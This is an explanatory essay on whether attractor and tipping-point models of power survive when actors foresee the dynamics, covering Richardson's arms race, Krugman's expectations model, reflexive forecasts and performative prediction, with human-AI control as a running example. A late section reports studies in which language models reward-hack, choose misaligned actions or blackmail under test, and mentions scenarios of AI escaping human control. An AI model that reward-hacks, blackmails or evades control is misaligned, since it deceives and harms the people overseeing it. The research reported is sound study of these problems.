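# Do attractor and tipping-point models of power still hold when the actors foresee the dynamics?

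## What attractor and tipping models of power say, and what they leave out

An attractor model of power describes mathematically how control shifts between rivals over time. The rivals may be two countries building weapons, a government and its citizens, or people and the AI systems they use. The modeller writes down a rule for how the balance of power changes, follows it forward, and looks for the balances at which change stops. There are often several, in which case the starting balance determines which one the rivals reach. The oldest formal example dates from 1919, when the meteorologist Lewis Fry Richardson published equations for the causes of war. Researchers still build such models, including several from 2026 about AI.

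Most attractor and tipping models of power assume that rivals follow a fixed rule and never consider where it is taking them. Governments, companies and voters can look ahead, and some will foresee an outcome they dislike early enough to do something about it. A forecast that would hold if they only reacted may therefore fail once they have read it.

### The basic terms

Let h be the share of important decisions that humans control, with AI systems controlling the rest. The value of h at a given moment is the *state*, the current distribution of power. A *law of motion* is the rule that gives the state's rate of change from where it is now. Take this one:

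dh/dt = h(1 − h)(h − 0.5)

At h = 0, h = 0.5 and h = 1, one of the three factors is zero, so h does not change. Between 0 and 0.5 the last factor is negative and h falls, while between 0.5 and 1 all three are positive and h rises. If h starts at 0.49, its initial speed is 0.49 × 0.51 × (−0.01), or about −0.0025, and it falls to 0. If h starts at 0.51, the initial speed is the same with the sign reversed, and it rises to 1.

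The two end points, 0 and 1, are *attractors*, meaning that a system near either one moves towards it and then stays there. All starting states below 0.5 form the *basin of attraction* of 0, and all those above form the basin of 1. The boundary between the basins, 0.5, is the *tipping point*. A system exactly at 0.5 would stay there, but any disturbance would send it towards 0 or 1.

Solving the equation shows that (h − 0.5)²/(h(1 − h)) grows in proportion to e^(t/2), so h takes 9.3 units of time to fall from 0.49 to 0.40 but only 7.5 to fall from 0.40 to 0.10. The system looks almost stationary near the tipping point, which is also where a small shock matters most. A shock that lowers h from 0.51 to 0.49 changes which end state the system reaches, while a shock ten times as large, from 0.90 to 0.70, only delays its approach to the same end state.

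The equation is an illustration. Nobody has measured h, the tipping point is 0.5 to keep the arithmetic simple, and no real balance of power can be described by one number.

*The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026), however, is a published counterpart. It models a human and an AI population that affect each other's growth. AI systems that share weights and infrastructure sometimes fail together, and people then help to restore them. Some people first check which systems have benefited humans and help only those, while the rest help indiscriminately. Checking takes resources, so it is worthwhile only if the AI population has come to behave well, which happens only if enough people check. Provided the checkers keep enough of the benefit for themselves, they spread to the whole population if their share is above a critical level and die out if it is well below.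 If everyone enjoys the benefit equally, checking disappears whatever the initial share of checkers. Unlike the fixed tipping point of 0.5 in the example above, the critical share falls as AI systems become more numerous relative to humans, so a group of checkers that is slightly too small can still survive if AI spreads fast enough.

No one in this model deliberates. Humans inherit one of two types, and Lo and Zhao say they do not assume AI systems reason about human welfare or choose to cooperate. Yet they conclude by urging people to establish good evaluation and targeted support while humans can still shape the outcome. That advice is for people who can foresee the tipping point and act on it, whom the model does not include.

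### Richardson's arms race

Richardson's state consists of two numbers, the arms x of country A and the arms y of country B. His law of motion, as Smith (2020), in *The Influence of the Richardson Arms Race Model*, sets it out, is a pair of equations:

dx/dt = ky − ax + g

dy/dt = lx − by + h₀

The coefficients k and l measure how strongly each country arms in response to the other's weapons. The coefficients a and b measure how much a country's own stock of weapons slows its arming, which Richardson attributed to fatigue and expense. The constants g and h₀ (unrelated to the share h) represent grievances, which would push a country to arm even if its rival had no weapons; they are negative for a contented country. Smith points out that a and b could just as well represent bureaucratic inertia, or the speed at which a country adjusts to the arms level it wants, without any change to the equations.

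To find the resting point, set both rates of change to zero and solve:

x* = (bg + kh₀)/(ab − kl)

y* = (lg + ah₀)/(ab − kl)

Whether the system returns there after a disturbance depends on the deviations X = x − x* and Y = y − y*. Substituting them removes the constants and leaves dX/dt = kY − aX and dY/dt = lX − bY. Solutions that grow or shrink like e^(λt) must satisfy

λ² + (a + b)λ + (ab − kl) = 0

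Both roots are real, with a negative sum, −(a + b), and a product of ab − kl. If ab is greater than kl, the product is positive, so both roots are negative and every deviation dies away. If ab is less than kl, one root is positive and the deviation grows without limit. One extra unit of arms in B raises the level at which A would settle by k/a, and each unit of that increase raises B's level by l/b. The original unit therefore adds a further kl/(ab) units to B, and these successive increases shrink if that fraction is below one.

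For a stable case, let k = l = 1, a = b = 2 and g = h₀ = 1. Then ab = 4, kl = 1, and the resting point is (1, 1). Suppose A starts with 4 units of weapons and B with none. After one unit of time, A has 1.47 and B has 1.27. After three, A has given up most of its weapons, B has acquired some, and both are at about 1.05.

A runaway case comes from swapping reaction and drag, so that k = l = 2 and a = b = 1, and making both countries content, with g = h₀ = −1. The resting point is still (1, 1), but now ab = 1 and kl = 4. If both start at 1.1, each follows 1 + 0.1e^t and has 3.0 units at t = 3 and 15.8 at t = 5. If both start at 0.9, they disarm completely by t = 2.3. (Richardson allowed the numbers to go below zero, reading them as threat minus cooperation.) The tipping point is now the line x + y = 2. The countries' combined arms grow without limit if they start above 2 and fall if they start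 below it. Neither country in this example bears the other ill will. The lecture notes *Richardsonian Models of War Psychology* draw attention to this case and quote Richardson's view that "much of what is blamed as aggressive intentions" is really defensiveness, a large k or l mistaken for a large g.

Richardson tried the model on the years before 1914. He compared the combined defence budgets of France and Russia with those of Germany and Austria-Hungary and, for simplicity, gave both alliances the same coefficients, although the Franco-Russian total was 37 per cent larger in 1909. Under that assumption, the yearly increases in total spending should fall on a straight line when plotted against the total. The total rose from £199.2 million in 1909 to £204.8 million, £214.9 million, £238.7 million and then £289.0 million in 1913, and the four increases lie close to a line. The lecture notes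 estimate that its slope, k − a, is about 0.73 a year and that the increase is zero at a total of about £195 million. Richardson put this point at £194 million, in the passage of *Arms and Insecurity* that Futility Closet's *The Tipping Point* (2016) reproduces. Spending in 1909 was therefore about £4 or £5 million above the tipping point. Richardson wrote that foreign politics had then shown "a rather machine-like quality".

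The fit is impressive but very sensitive to the choice of tipping point. If the model is run forward from 1909 at a rate of 0.73, a tipping point of £194 million gives a 1913 total of £290 million, which is almost exactly right, but a tipping point of £195 million gives £273 million. Four data points are too few to settle which is correct, and the slope comes from the same data. Smith raises the deeper problem that spending would also grow exponentially if each country armed for domestic reasons and ignored the other. According to Smith's summary, later attempts to estimate the equations have found limited evidence of stable relationships. India and Pakistan looked like a good case from 1962 to 1997, but the pattern seems to have broken down around the time both became nuclear powers.

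Variants of the Richardson model continue to appear. *Stability analysis of Richardson models with delay for confrontation between two countries* (2026), for example, adds a delay to each side's response and works out when the arms race still settles.

### Rivals who do not stop to think

Richardson acknowledges on page 12 of *Arms and Insecurity* that his equations show "what people would do if they did not stop to think", a remark Smith finds enigmatic. Fearon (2011), in *Arming and Arms Races*, criticizes these models because their states "react automatically" and nobody decides how much to build or whether to attack. His own model of arming includes both choices.

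One reply to Fearon is that a Richardson equation is compatible with deliberate choice. Schelling (1963), in *War Without Pain, and Other Models*, noted that the same mathematics can be reached by starting from each country's preferences. The economist Kenneth Boulding began with the arms level each country would prefer, given what the other has, and derived the adjustment process from that. But a country that picks its best response to the rival's present arsenal is still following a *myopic rule*, meaning that it responds to present conditions and ignores where the system is heading, including what its own purchases will lead the rival to buy next year.

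Recent models of AI mostly keep to such rules. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) models a race between offensive and defensive capability with two coupled equations descended directly from Richardson's, and a boundary separates containment from runaway. The paper describes differential games, in which each side optimises against the other over time, as the natural language for such a contest, but does not use them. In *Human-AI Co-Evolution and Epistemic Collapse* (2026), a tolerable equilibrium depends on outside correction, such as data curation, and the system drifts to a low-diversity attractor when correction is too weak. The amount of correction is an input, so no actor in the model increases it on noticing the drift.

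Accounts without equations can have the same gap. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises several stories of slow human decline, including one in which society passes a tipping point and loses control to AI systems that people never challenge. Interest in finding such tipping points is still growing. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) lists the search for them among the research priorities of Kulveit and colleagues, who argue that human influence may erode gradually.

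### Foresight, patience and equilibrium

*Foresight* means choosing now based on the states that one's own and others' choices will lead to. It requires both seeing the future and caring about it. Economists measure how much an actor cares about the future with a *discount rate* r, the rate at which the weight of a future gain or loss shrinks with time, or a *discount factor* δ, the weight that remains after one period. For a period of one year, δ = e^(−r), so a rate of 0.05 gives a factor of 0.95 and a rate of 0.5 gives 0.61. A patient actor has a low r and therefore a δ near 1.

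Patience matters a great deal near a tipping point, where the damage arrives late. If h is 0.49 and one unit of time is a year, human control falls to 0.10 after about 17 years. A loss at that date weighs 43 per cent as much as the same loss today at r = 0.05, but only 0.02 per cent as much at r = 0.5. An actor with r = 0.5 who has read and fully believed the forecast will therefore still behave much like one who has not.

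*Weak, Despotic, or Inclusive?* (Acemoglu and Robinson, 2022) models a contest between the elite that runs a state and the society it governs, and shows that patience can change the attractors. Each side invests in its own capacity, and the stronger side is more likely to win a fight over the country's income. Extra capacity improves the odds most when the two are evenly matched, so close rivals keep investing and a side that has fallen far behind stops. Capacity also takes more investment to build from a low base. When the players are short-lived and care only about the present contest, the model has three attractors: a despotic state in which society has no capacity, a weak state in which the elite has none, and an inclusive state in which both have a great deal. Acemoglu and Robinson place Prussia, Montenegro and Switzerland in the three basins, respectively, and trace their divergence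 to fairly small differences around 1600.

They then let the players live longer and look ahead. With the rest of the contest unchanged, the three attractors survive if the discount rate is high enough. If it is low enough, only the inclusive state remains, and the system reaches it from every starting point. The proposition gives no general figure for "low enough" and leaves open what happens at rates in between, so it doesn't determine which case Prussia was in. But it shows that the number of attractors, and therefore the existence of a tipping point, can depend on how much the players value the future.

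In Richardson's model, an *equilibrium* is a resting point. In game theory, where actors look ahead, it is a set of plans, one for each actor, such that no actor can do better by changing only its own plan. Fearon uses a stricter version, in which each state's plan must cover every possible arms level, including levels that never occur, and must be the best available from each of them. The plans for levels that never occur matter because a rival's planned reply may be what keeps a state from attacking.

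### What a foreseeing actor can do

An actor who expects the state to drift toward an unwelcome outcome can *move early*. With h at 0.49, a push of slightly more than 0.01 puts it in the other basin; 9.3 units of time later, the push must be ten times as large. But an actor who would gain from a lower h can tip it from 0.51 with an equally small push, so foresight may start a scramble where the fixed rule predicts almost no movement. A *preventive* move aims to stop a later shift of power to a rival, while a *preemptive* move responds to an attack that the actor expects immediately.

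It can also *build a coalition*. The share h counts all humans together, but no single body acts for them. Suppose four groups could each raise h by 0.004 from 0.49. One or two groups would achieve nothing lasting, but any three would raise h past 0.5. Each group would therefore prefer to let the other three act. The Swiss cantons of Uri, Schwyz and Unterwalden faced a similar problem in 1291, when they swore to come to one another's aid, and in 1315 their joint army defeated the Habsburgs at Morgarten. Acemoglu and Robinson tell this history, but their equations treat society as a single player, so the model leaves out the coalition-building that made society strong.

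An actor can also *bind itself*, giving up some freedom to act later so that others have less reason to fear it now. The Swiss charter did some of this too, by laying down how the cantons would resolve disputes among themselves, and men repeatedly renewed the oaths. Unlike pooling strength, binding requires others to trust a promise about the distant future, and it is hardest for the party whose promise matters most. Mohseni (2026) gives the standard argument in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*. Nobody has reason to believe a rising side that promises to honour the present bargain after it has gained the upper hand, so its weakening rival may choose to strike while it still can. This *commitment problem* makes moving early attractive when binding fails.

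Anyone who wants to rely on an attractor model of power therefore has six questions to put to it:

1. Does the forecast change the outcome once the actors learn of it?
2. If choices that look ahead replace the fixed rule, which attractors are left, and does the starting state still decide between them?
3. Who gains by acting before power shifts, and how soon?
4. Which coalitions could block the shift or force it through, and would their members still want to once they considered where it would end?
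5. Can the party that will be stronger later make a promise that the others have reason to believe?
6. How far ahead do the actors really see, and are they able to act on what they see?

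## Check whether the forecast changes the outcome

A *reflexive forecast* changes the outcome it describes once the actors learn of it, and any published forecast about power might be reflexive. Predicting a comet's return does not alter its orbit, but if an analyst predicts that one government will soon overpower another, both governments may act differently as a result. Some social events cannot be predicted both publicly and correctly, though some critics go too far and conclude that none can. Anyone using an attractor model can check for the cases where this problem arises.

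### Self-fulfilling and self-defeating forecasts

*The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (Merton, 1948) defines a self-fulfilling prophecy as a false belief that prompts behaviour that makes it true. In one fictitious example, depositors hear a rumour that a solvent bank is insolvent. They rush to withdraw their savings, the bank cannot pay everyone at once, and it fails. In another example, the representatives of two nations believe that war between them is inevitable. Each nation answers the other's "offensive" moves with "defensive" ones, and their stockpiles grow until war breaks out.

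In the runaway version of Richardson's arms race model, a small increase in arms can change the outcome. Two contented countries with 0.9 units of arms each would disarm if left alone. But if a prediction of war first leads each to buy another 0.2 units, they cross the tipping point and their arms grow without limit. The prediction will then look correct, but only because the countries reacted to it.

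Merton mentions the opposite case, the "suicidal prophecy", only in a footnote, but it matters just as much here. The example model predicts that human control, h, will fall from 0.49 to 0. If that prediction frightens people into raising h to 0.51, h will rise to 1 instead. The philosopher Karl Popper used the term *Oedipus effect* for both cases, after the king whose father tried to escape a prophecy and thereby brought it about.

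Biggs (2011), in *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies*, distinguishes a reflexive forecast from an ordinary one by asking what would have happened if the actors had believed something else. Merton's bank would have survived if its depositors had thought it sound, but an insolvent bank would have failed anyway. Researchers can sometimes make this comparison experimentally, for instance by telling teachers that randomly chosen pupils have unusual promise. Economic historians check how many bank failures they can predict from the banks' earlier finances and from outside shocks. Panic is a plausible explanation for the rest.

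In an attractor model, whether a forecast changes the outcome depends heavily on the starting state. Deep inside a basin, a small reaction to the forecast does not change the final state, so the forecast can remain correct even when widely publicized. People most want forecasts near a tipping point, but that is where their reactions can most easily make a forecast wrong.

### When a public forecast can still be accurate

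Let p be the published probability of some event, and let f(p) be its actual probability after everyone has reacted to p. The forecast is accurate if f(p) = p. In 1954 two papers argued that an accurate p exists under mild conditions. Herbert Simon wrote about election polls, which may lead voters to join the winning side or rally to the underdog. Grunberg and Modigliani (1954), in *The Predictability of Social Events*, considered a market whose suppliers respond to a published price forecast. Both papers relied on a result in topology, Brouwer's fixed-point theorem. For a single probability, a simpler argument is enough:

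1. Suppose the forecaster publishes p = 0. The actual probability cannot be below 0, so f(p) − p is zero or positive.
2. Suppose the forecaster publishes p = 1. The actual probability cannot be above 1, so f(p) − p is zero or negative.
3. Suppose also that f is continuous, meaning that it has no jumps. As p moves from 0 to 1, f(p) − p then cannot get from positive to negative without passing through zero.
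4. Where it is zero, f(p) = p, and the forecast is accurate even though everyone has read it.

Brouwer's theorem extends this to forecasts of many quantities at once.

Suppose the risk of some disaster is f(p) = 0.9 − 0.6p, where p is the published forecast. The risk is 0.9 if the public expects no danger and takes no precautions, and each increase of 0.1 in the forecast prompts precautions that lower the risk by 0.06. A forecaster who ignores this reaction publishes 0.9, and the risk drops to 0.9 − 0.54 = 0.36. A published forecast is accurate only if p = 0.9 − 0.6p, which gives p = 0.5625.

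Suppose a single government decides whether to take precautions, and it acts only if the published risk p is at least 0.5. Precautions cut the risk from 0.8 to 0.1. No published forecast is then accurate: publishing 0.8 makes the risk 0.1, publishing 0.1 makes it 0.8, and the risk never takes any other value. The critics are right about this case, which is realistic for contests over power. When a few governments or companies decide whether to strike or hold back, one decision can make f jump. In an election with millions of voters, each with a slightly different threshold, f moves in steps too small to notice.

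An accurate forecast becomes possible again if the threshold is somewhat uncertain. Suppose it varies unpredictably from year to year, with every value between 0.45 and 0.55 equally likely. As p increases across that range, the chance that the government acts rises steadily, so f falls in a straight line from 0.8 to 0.1 and equals p at about 0.494.

Even if an accurate forecast exists, forecasters may be unable to find it. Palacio-Vera (2023) points out in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions* that Grunberg and Modigliani's forecaster must know the whole function f, including how far people believe the forecast. Jordan (1980) finds in *On the predictability of economic events* that a statistically correct public prediction may not exist at all, even in an otherwise well-behaved economy, unless the forecaster uses a very narrow class of data.

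### What the slope of f does to repeated forecasts

A forecaster who does not know f might publish a number, observe the result, publish that as the next forecast, and repeat. With f(p) = 0.9 − 0.6p and a first forecast of 0.9, the next forecasts are 0.36, 0.684, 0.490 and 0.606, and they continue towards the accurate value, 0.5625. Each error is −0.6 times the one before because the slope of f is −0.6. The forecasts settle whenever the slope near the accurate value lies between −1 and 1.

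In the example with the varying threshold, the slope is −7. A forecast of 0.49 is less than 0.004 from the accurate value, but if the forecaster uses each result as the next forecast, the results are 0.52, 0.31, and then 0.8 and 0.1 alternating forever. If the forecaster instead moves only a tenth of the way towards each new result, the error shrinks to a fifth of its size at every step. The first revision changes the forecast from 0.49 to 0.493.

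An upward slope means that a forecast tends to confirm itself, as in a bank run. Let f(p) = 3p² − 2p³ be the chance that a bank fails when the published chance is p. Only forecasts of 0, 0.5 and 1 are then accurate. If each result is published as the next forecast, a forecast of 0.4 leads to 0.352, then 0.284, and eventually to 0, while a forecast of 0.6 leads to 0.648 and eventually to 1. Repeated forecasting therefore has its own attractors at 0 and 1, and a tipping point at 0.5, where the slope is 1.5. Being right is a poor defence for the forecaster here, because a published prediction of either certain failure or certain survival would come true.

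Palacio-Vera links the two directions to two kinds of people. "Hermits" do the opposite of what they expect others to do, like drivers avoiding a road they expect to be busy. "Trackers" do the same as others, like depositors in a bank run. In his model, people revise their expectations after each mistake. With enough hermits, a correct public forecast is possible whenever a correct private one is, even if the forecaster does not know how many people believe it. If everyone is a tracker, the result depends on the forecast's credibility, and one that everyone believes can come true even when no correct private forecast was available.

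### The Lucas critique

Expectations can upset a model even when no one publishes a forecast. In *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976), the economist Robert Lucas argued that the behavioural rules economists estimate from past data depend on the policies people expected at the time. When a government uses such a rule to change policy, people change their expectations and the rule shifts. The standard example is the Phillips curve, the historical tendency for unemployment to be low when inflation is high. When governments tried to reduce unemployment by accepting higher inflation, workers and firms came to expect the inflation and built it into wages and prices, and the effect on unemployment faded.

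Suppose, for example, that a country in an arms race buys half a unit of arms for every unit it expects its rival to have next year, and that 90 per cent of any increase in the rival's arsenal normally lasts until then. An observer who compares the country's purchases with the rival's present arsenal will estimate a reaction coefficient of 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45. If the two countries sign a treaty under which only 30 per cent of any increase survives the year, the coefficient falls to 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15. When the rival next adds 10 units, the country buys 1.5 units in response, rather than the 4.5 predicted by the old estimate.

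The country's underlying policy, half a unit for each unit expected, has not changed. Lucas proposed modelling what people want and how they form expectations, then deriving the behavioural rule from that. His critique applies to an attractor model whose equations are estimated from historical data, because the attractors and tipping points depend on the estimated coefficients. It does not show that every coefficient will shift, since a reaction that reflects slow budgets or limited factory capacity may stay the same under a new policy.

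### Performative prediction

Machine-learning researchers have studied the same problem in models that are repeatedly retrained. A bank that predicts a high risk of default may charge the borrower a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. The bank's next model will then learn from data that the last one helped to create. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) calls a model *performatively stable* if it makes the best possible predictions for the data that result from using it, so that retraining on those data would leave it unchanged.

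They prove that repeated retraining converges to a single stable model if

ε < γ/β

Here ε measures how strongly the data respond to a change in the model. The loss is the penalty for wrong predictions. Its curvature is at least γ, and its gradient changes at a rate of at most β. Each round of retraining multiplies the distance from the stable model by at most εβ/γ, and the condition keeps this factor below one. When the model is a single probability and the loss is the squared error, β and γ are equal, so the condition becomes ε < 1, which is the rule about slopes again. For example, 0.9 − 0.6p has ε = 0.6 and settles. If ε is γ/β or more, retraining can fail to converge, and Perdomo and colleagues give an example with a jump, much like the single government's, in which no stable model exists.

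A stable model does not always have the smallest error. Perdomo and colleagues show this with a biased coin. With illustrative numbers, heads has probability 0.7 + 0.2s when the model predicts 0.5 + s. The stable prediction is 0.75, which is accurate and has an expected squared error of 0.1875. A prediction of 0.833 is inaccurate, because heads then has probability 0.767, but its expected squared error is only 0.1833. The exaggerated prediction makes the coin more lopsided, so its outcome is easier to predict. A forecaster rewarded for small errors therefore has a reason to push events towards certainty, which is troubling if the events are shifts of power.

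Later work relaxes the conditions for stability. According to the survey *Performative Prediction: Past and Future* (2023), researchers have proved convergence for several parties retraining at once, and for generative models that learn partly from their own output, provided that output remains a small share of the data. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (2026) gives related stability results for language models. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) makes no assumptions about how the world responds. It proves that any learning method whose average loss approaches that of the best fixed model in hindsight will reach a form of performative stability. However, the guarantee applies to a mixture of models rather than a single model, since a single stable model may not exist or may be extremely hard to compute.

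In the single-government example, suppose the forecaster publishes 0.49 with probability 4/7 and 0.50 with probability 3/7. The risk is 0.8 after the first forecast and 0.1 after the second, which averages exactly 0.5. The forecasts are accurate on average, although each one is badly wrong. Average accuracy may be enough for a lender with thousands of customers, but it is little use to a government facing one irreversible loss of power.

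The 2020 theory also assumes that the same model always produces the same response, but in a contest over power the response depends on the system's current state. A warning that people could act on at h = 0.49 may come too late at h = 0.10.

### When the subject of the forecast is an AI system

Language models are trained on text that includes forecasts about AI, and researchers can control which forecasts are included. Developers first *pretrain* a model to predict text, much of it from the internet, and then *post-train* it to behave as an assistant. Internet text includes many predictions that AI systems will deceive people and seize power. A model might learn from these predictions that AI systems behave this way, and then do so itself.

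*Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, by Hu, Wright and colleagues (January 2025), describes an early test at the AI company Anthropic. The researchers trained models on invented documents about Anthropic's assistant, Claude. One set described Claude as prone to *reward hacking*, which means getting a high score in a way that violates the intent of the task, but gave no demonstrations. In one of the most capable models, this set raised the rate of reward hacking from 4.7 to 9.1 per cent. A set that described Claude as never reward hacking lowered the rate to 3.5 per cent.

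In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained four 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch and varied only the text about AI. For two of the models, invented documents made up about 1 per cent of the training data. The researchers then gave each model thousands of scenarios with two possible actions, one of which was *misaligned*, meaning contrary to what the model's developers intend. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action before post-training.

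| Text about AI in the training data | Scenarios like those in the added documents | Other scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about misaligned AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

Training text about AI clearly affected the models' choices. Extra bad examples, beyond those already on the web, had little effect in the first kind of scenario and none in the second, but good examples had a much larger effect. The test was simple, with two options and no real task to carry out, and the researchers had the resources for only one training run per model.

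The effect of the training documents is less clear after post-training. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, Tice and colleagues' post-trained models chose the misaligned action 34 per cent of the time after training on ordinary web text and 9 per cent after the good examples. The model trained on extra bad examples also behaved better than the one trained on ordinary text. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, from March 2026, reports a similarly odd result. Its researchers trained a larger model on 230,000 of the same documents and then trained it to reason about mathematics and code. The good and bad documents still shifted answers to Tice and colleagues' questions in the expected directions, but by less. In more realistic conversations, models trained on either kind did as well as or better than models trained without them. On tasks where the model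 acts on its own, the average differences disappeared.

Anthropic had more success with a different mixture. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) used documents about Claude's constitution, the company's statement of how Claude should behave, and stories about admirable AI systems. In a test that tempts a model to blackmail someone, the blackmail rate fell from 65 to 19 per cent, and improvements from this kind of training lasted through later reinforcement learning. Kutasov and colleagues think a model falls back on what it learned in pretraining when its safety training does not cover the situation.

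The effect can also be fragile. Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, trained a model on 190 million tokens (short pieces of text) about a charter for assigning crews to trading ships, then on 8,192 examples of the task in which the charter's choice was also the most profitable. When the charter and profit later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90 per cent of the time. Replacing 164 of the examples with ones that favoured profit over the charter cut this to 13 per cent. In conversation the two versions endorsed the charter about equally often, so questioning them would not have revealed the change.

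These results bear on whether people should publish gloomy forecasts about AI. AI Futures Project's *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy* defends the group's own scenario, in which AI systems escape human control. It argues that one more story makes little difference, that post-training matters more than pretraining, and that developers can filter their data if the problem proves real. The experiments support the first point fairly well, since even thousands of extra documents per scenario had only a modest effect. They support the second less well, because Kutasov and colleagues' gains survived later training, as did some of Hu and colleagues' effects, though much weakened. Researchers do not yet know whether f slopes up or down for a finished model, because reading about misaligned AI has made models worse in some tests and better in others.

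### Forecasts that begin with "if"

An *unconditional* forecast gives the probability of an event, taking everyone's reactions into account. A *conditional* forecast gives the probability under a stated condition, such as "if nobody acts". *Predictions about catastrophic risks are often self-defeating*, an online essay, recommends conditional forecasts because a warning of disaster can prompt the measures that prevent it. In the first worked example, the risk is 0.9 if nobody takes precautions. That forecast remains true even after its publication lowers the actual risk to 0.36. The essay adds that some disagreement about AI risk may arise because forecasters assume different responses without saying so, and some of them underestimate how much society will adapt, an error known as sleepwalk bias.

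Conditional forecasts also ease a conflict between accuracy and safety, because a statement such as "the risk is 0.9 if nobody acts" is both alarming and true. With an unconditional forecast, publishing the accurate figure of 0.5625 leaves the risk at 0.5625, but exaggerating it to 0.9 reduces the risk to 0.36. The essay suggests that climate scientists face this choice, because a forecast that allows for society's response might weaken the worry that drives that response. Exaggeration works only until readers notice it and stop reacting.

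Adding an "if" to a forecast protects it from the effects of publication only if the condition covers every route by which publication could change the outcome. Suppose a forecaster publishes that a bank has a 10 per cent chance of failing if the central bank does not lend to it. The condition specifies what the central bank does, but depositors may still panic when they read the forecast. "If nobody acts" does not work for an arms race, because the countries in it act all the time. An attractor model supports a condition closer to "if everyone keeps responding to present conditions as they have in the past". Publishing a forecast in that form does not make it false, provided the model's law of motion is right. Lucas's critique then becomes a reason to doubt that the condition will hold.

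A forecast is harder to test if people act on it, because nobody sees what would have happened otherwise and the forecaster can excuse any failure by saying that someone must have intervened. The forecaster should say in advance what counts as intervention and predict some results that will arrive before any intervention can take effect. With h at 0.49, for example, the model predicts a fall to 0.40 within 9.3 units of time, and a much faster or slower fall would count against it whatever people did later.

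A decision-maker also needs to know which probability the forecast gives. An insurer setting a premium wants the unconditional probability, which is 0.5625 if the forecaster has found the accurate public figure. A legislature deciding whether to pay for precautions needs at least two conditional probabilities, one with the precautions and one without. The forecast "0.9 if nobody acts" gives only the second. It shows that the danger is serious, but not which measures would work or whether other people will take them anyway.

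That last gap can determine whether anyone acts. In the example of the four groups, any three could together lift h past the tipping point. All four may accept that human control will fall to zero if nobody acts, but a group that expects to act alone has no reason to try. A group that expects exactly two others to act has good reason to join them, because its contribution decides the outcome. Each group therefore has to forecast what the others will do while they are trying to forecast what it will do.

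## Replace fixed rules of motion with choices that look ahead

A worker deciding whether to join a growing industry has the same problem as the four groups, because the move pays only if enough others make it too. *History vs. Expectations* (Krugman, 1989 working paper; 1991 journal article) takes a model of this choice that has a tipping point and works out what remains of the tipping point once workers look ahead. The model is simple enough to solve by hand.

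Workers choose between two industries. One pays a fixed wage. In the other, output per worker rises with the number employed, so the wage rises too. This second industry pays better than the first if its share of workers, h, is above 0.5, and worse if h is below 0.5. In the traditional account, which goes back to the economist Alfred Marshall, workers move gradually towards whichever industry currently pays more. If h starts above 0.5, it grows to 1, and if it starts below 0.5, it shrinks to 0, so history decides the outcome by setting the starting share.

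Krugman objects that this account never explains why workers move gradually. If moving were free, they would all move at once to the industry where they expected everyone else to be, and the starting share would not matter. They must move slowly because moving is costly. But anyone who pays to move will care about wages for years afterwards, and those wages depend on where other workers go. Each move is therefore an investment, and workers have to forecast what everyone else will do to judge its value. A model with slow adjustment therefore needs to include expectations, because the costs that slow workers down also make them look ahead.

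### Krugman's two equations

Moving costs more when many people move at once. Each mover pays |dh/dt|/v, where v is the speed of adjustment. Let q be the value today of being in the second industry instead of the first. If q were higher than the cost of moving, more people would move and drive the cost up, so the two must be equal:

dh/dt = vq

If q is negative, people move the other way.

The other equation treats q like the price of a share. An asset worth q has to earn the normal rate of return, rq. Part of that comes from the present difference in wages, s(h − 0.5), where s is the strength of the increasing returns. The rest comes from any rise in q itself. So rq = s(h − 0.5) + dq/dt, or

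dq/dt = rq − s(h − 0.5)

(Krugman writes β for s and γ for v.) A myopic worker assumes the present wage difference will last forever, so q equals s(h − 0.5)/r. Substituting this into the first equation gives dh/dt = (sv/r)(h − 0.5), a fixed rule with a tipping point at 0.5. Krugman's workers instead forecast h correctly, so q is the value of the wage differences that actually follow.

The same equations can illustrate a shift of control between humans and AI. In this version, thousands of organisations each choose whether people or AI systems make one important decision, and h is again the share of these decisions that people make. Each organisation finds it easier to do what most others do, because suppliers, staff and regulators adapt to the common arrangement. s measures how much an organisation gains by matching the majority, and v measures how easily organisations can switch. This reading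 of h is again only an illustration.

### When expectations can overrule history

Differentiating the first equation and using the second to remove q gives

d²h/dt² − r(dh/dt) + sv(h − 0.5) = 0

Solutions in which h − 0.5 grows like e^(λt) must satisfy λ² − rλ + sv = 0, so

λ = (r ± √(r² − 4sv))/2

If r² is at least 4sv, both roots are real and positive, so a path that ends at h = 1, traced backwards in time, falls towards 0.5 without crossing it. Every path to 1 therefore starts above 0.5, and every path to 0 starts below it. The basins are exactly those of the myopic rule, even though the workers have perfect foresight.

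If r² is less than 4sv, the roots are complex and h swings around 0.5, more widely as time goes on. The path to 1 can now cross 0.5, so it can start from a share below 0.5, and the path to 0 can likewise start above 0.5. Krugman calls the range of starting shares from which h can reach either end the *overlap*. Outside the overlap, the starting share determines which end h reaches. Inside it, h goes to 1 if everyone expects 1 and to 0 if everyone expects 0.

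An overlap requires r² < 4sv, so a high enough discount rate r, or a low enough s or v, rules it out. When r is high, people care little about the future, and therefore about where others will go. When s is low, they gain little from joining others. When v is low, wages will stay near their present level for a long time, whatever anyone expects.

Krugman's numerical example has s = 1 and r = 0.1, so the overlap disappears when v falls to 0.0025. Above that, the lower edge of Krugman's overlap is

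0.5 − (√(sv)/2r)·e^(−rT/2), with T = (π − arctan(2ω/r))/ω and ω = √(4sv − r²)/2

Here T is the time the path takes from the lower edge to h = 1. At v = 0.01, ω is 0.0866, T is 24.2 and the lower edge is at 0.35, so by symmetry the overlap runs from 0.35 to 0.65. At v = 0.03, the overlap runs from 0.006 to 0.994, so history has almost no role.

### A correction to the numbers

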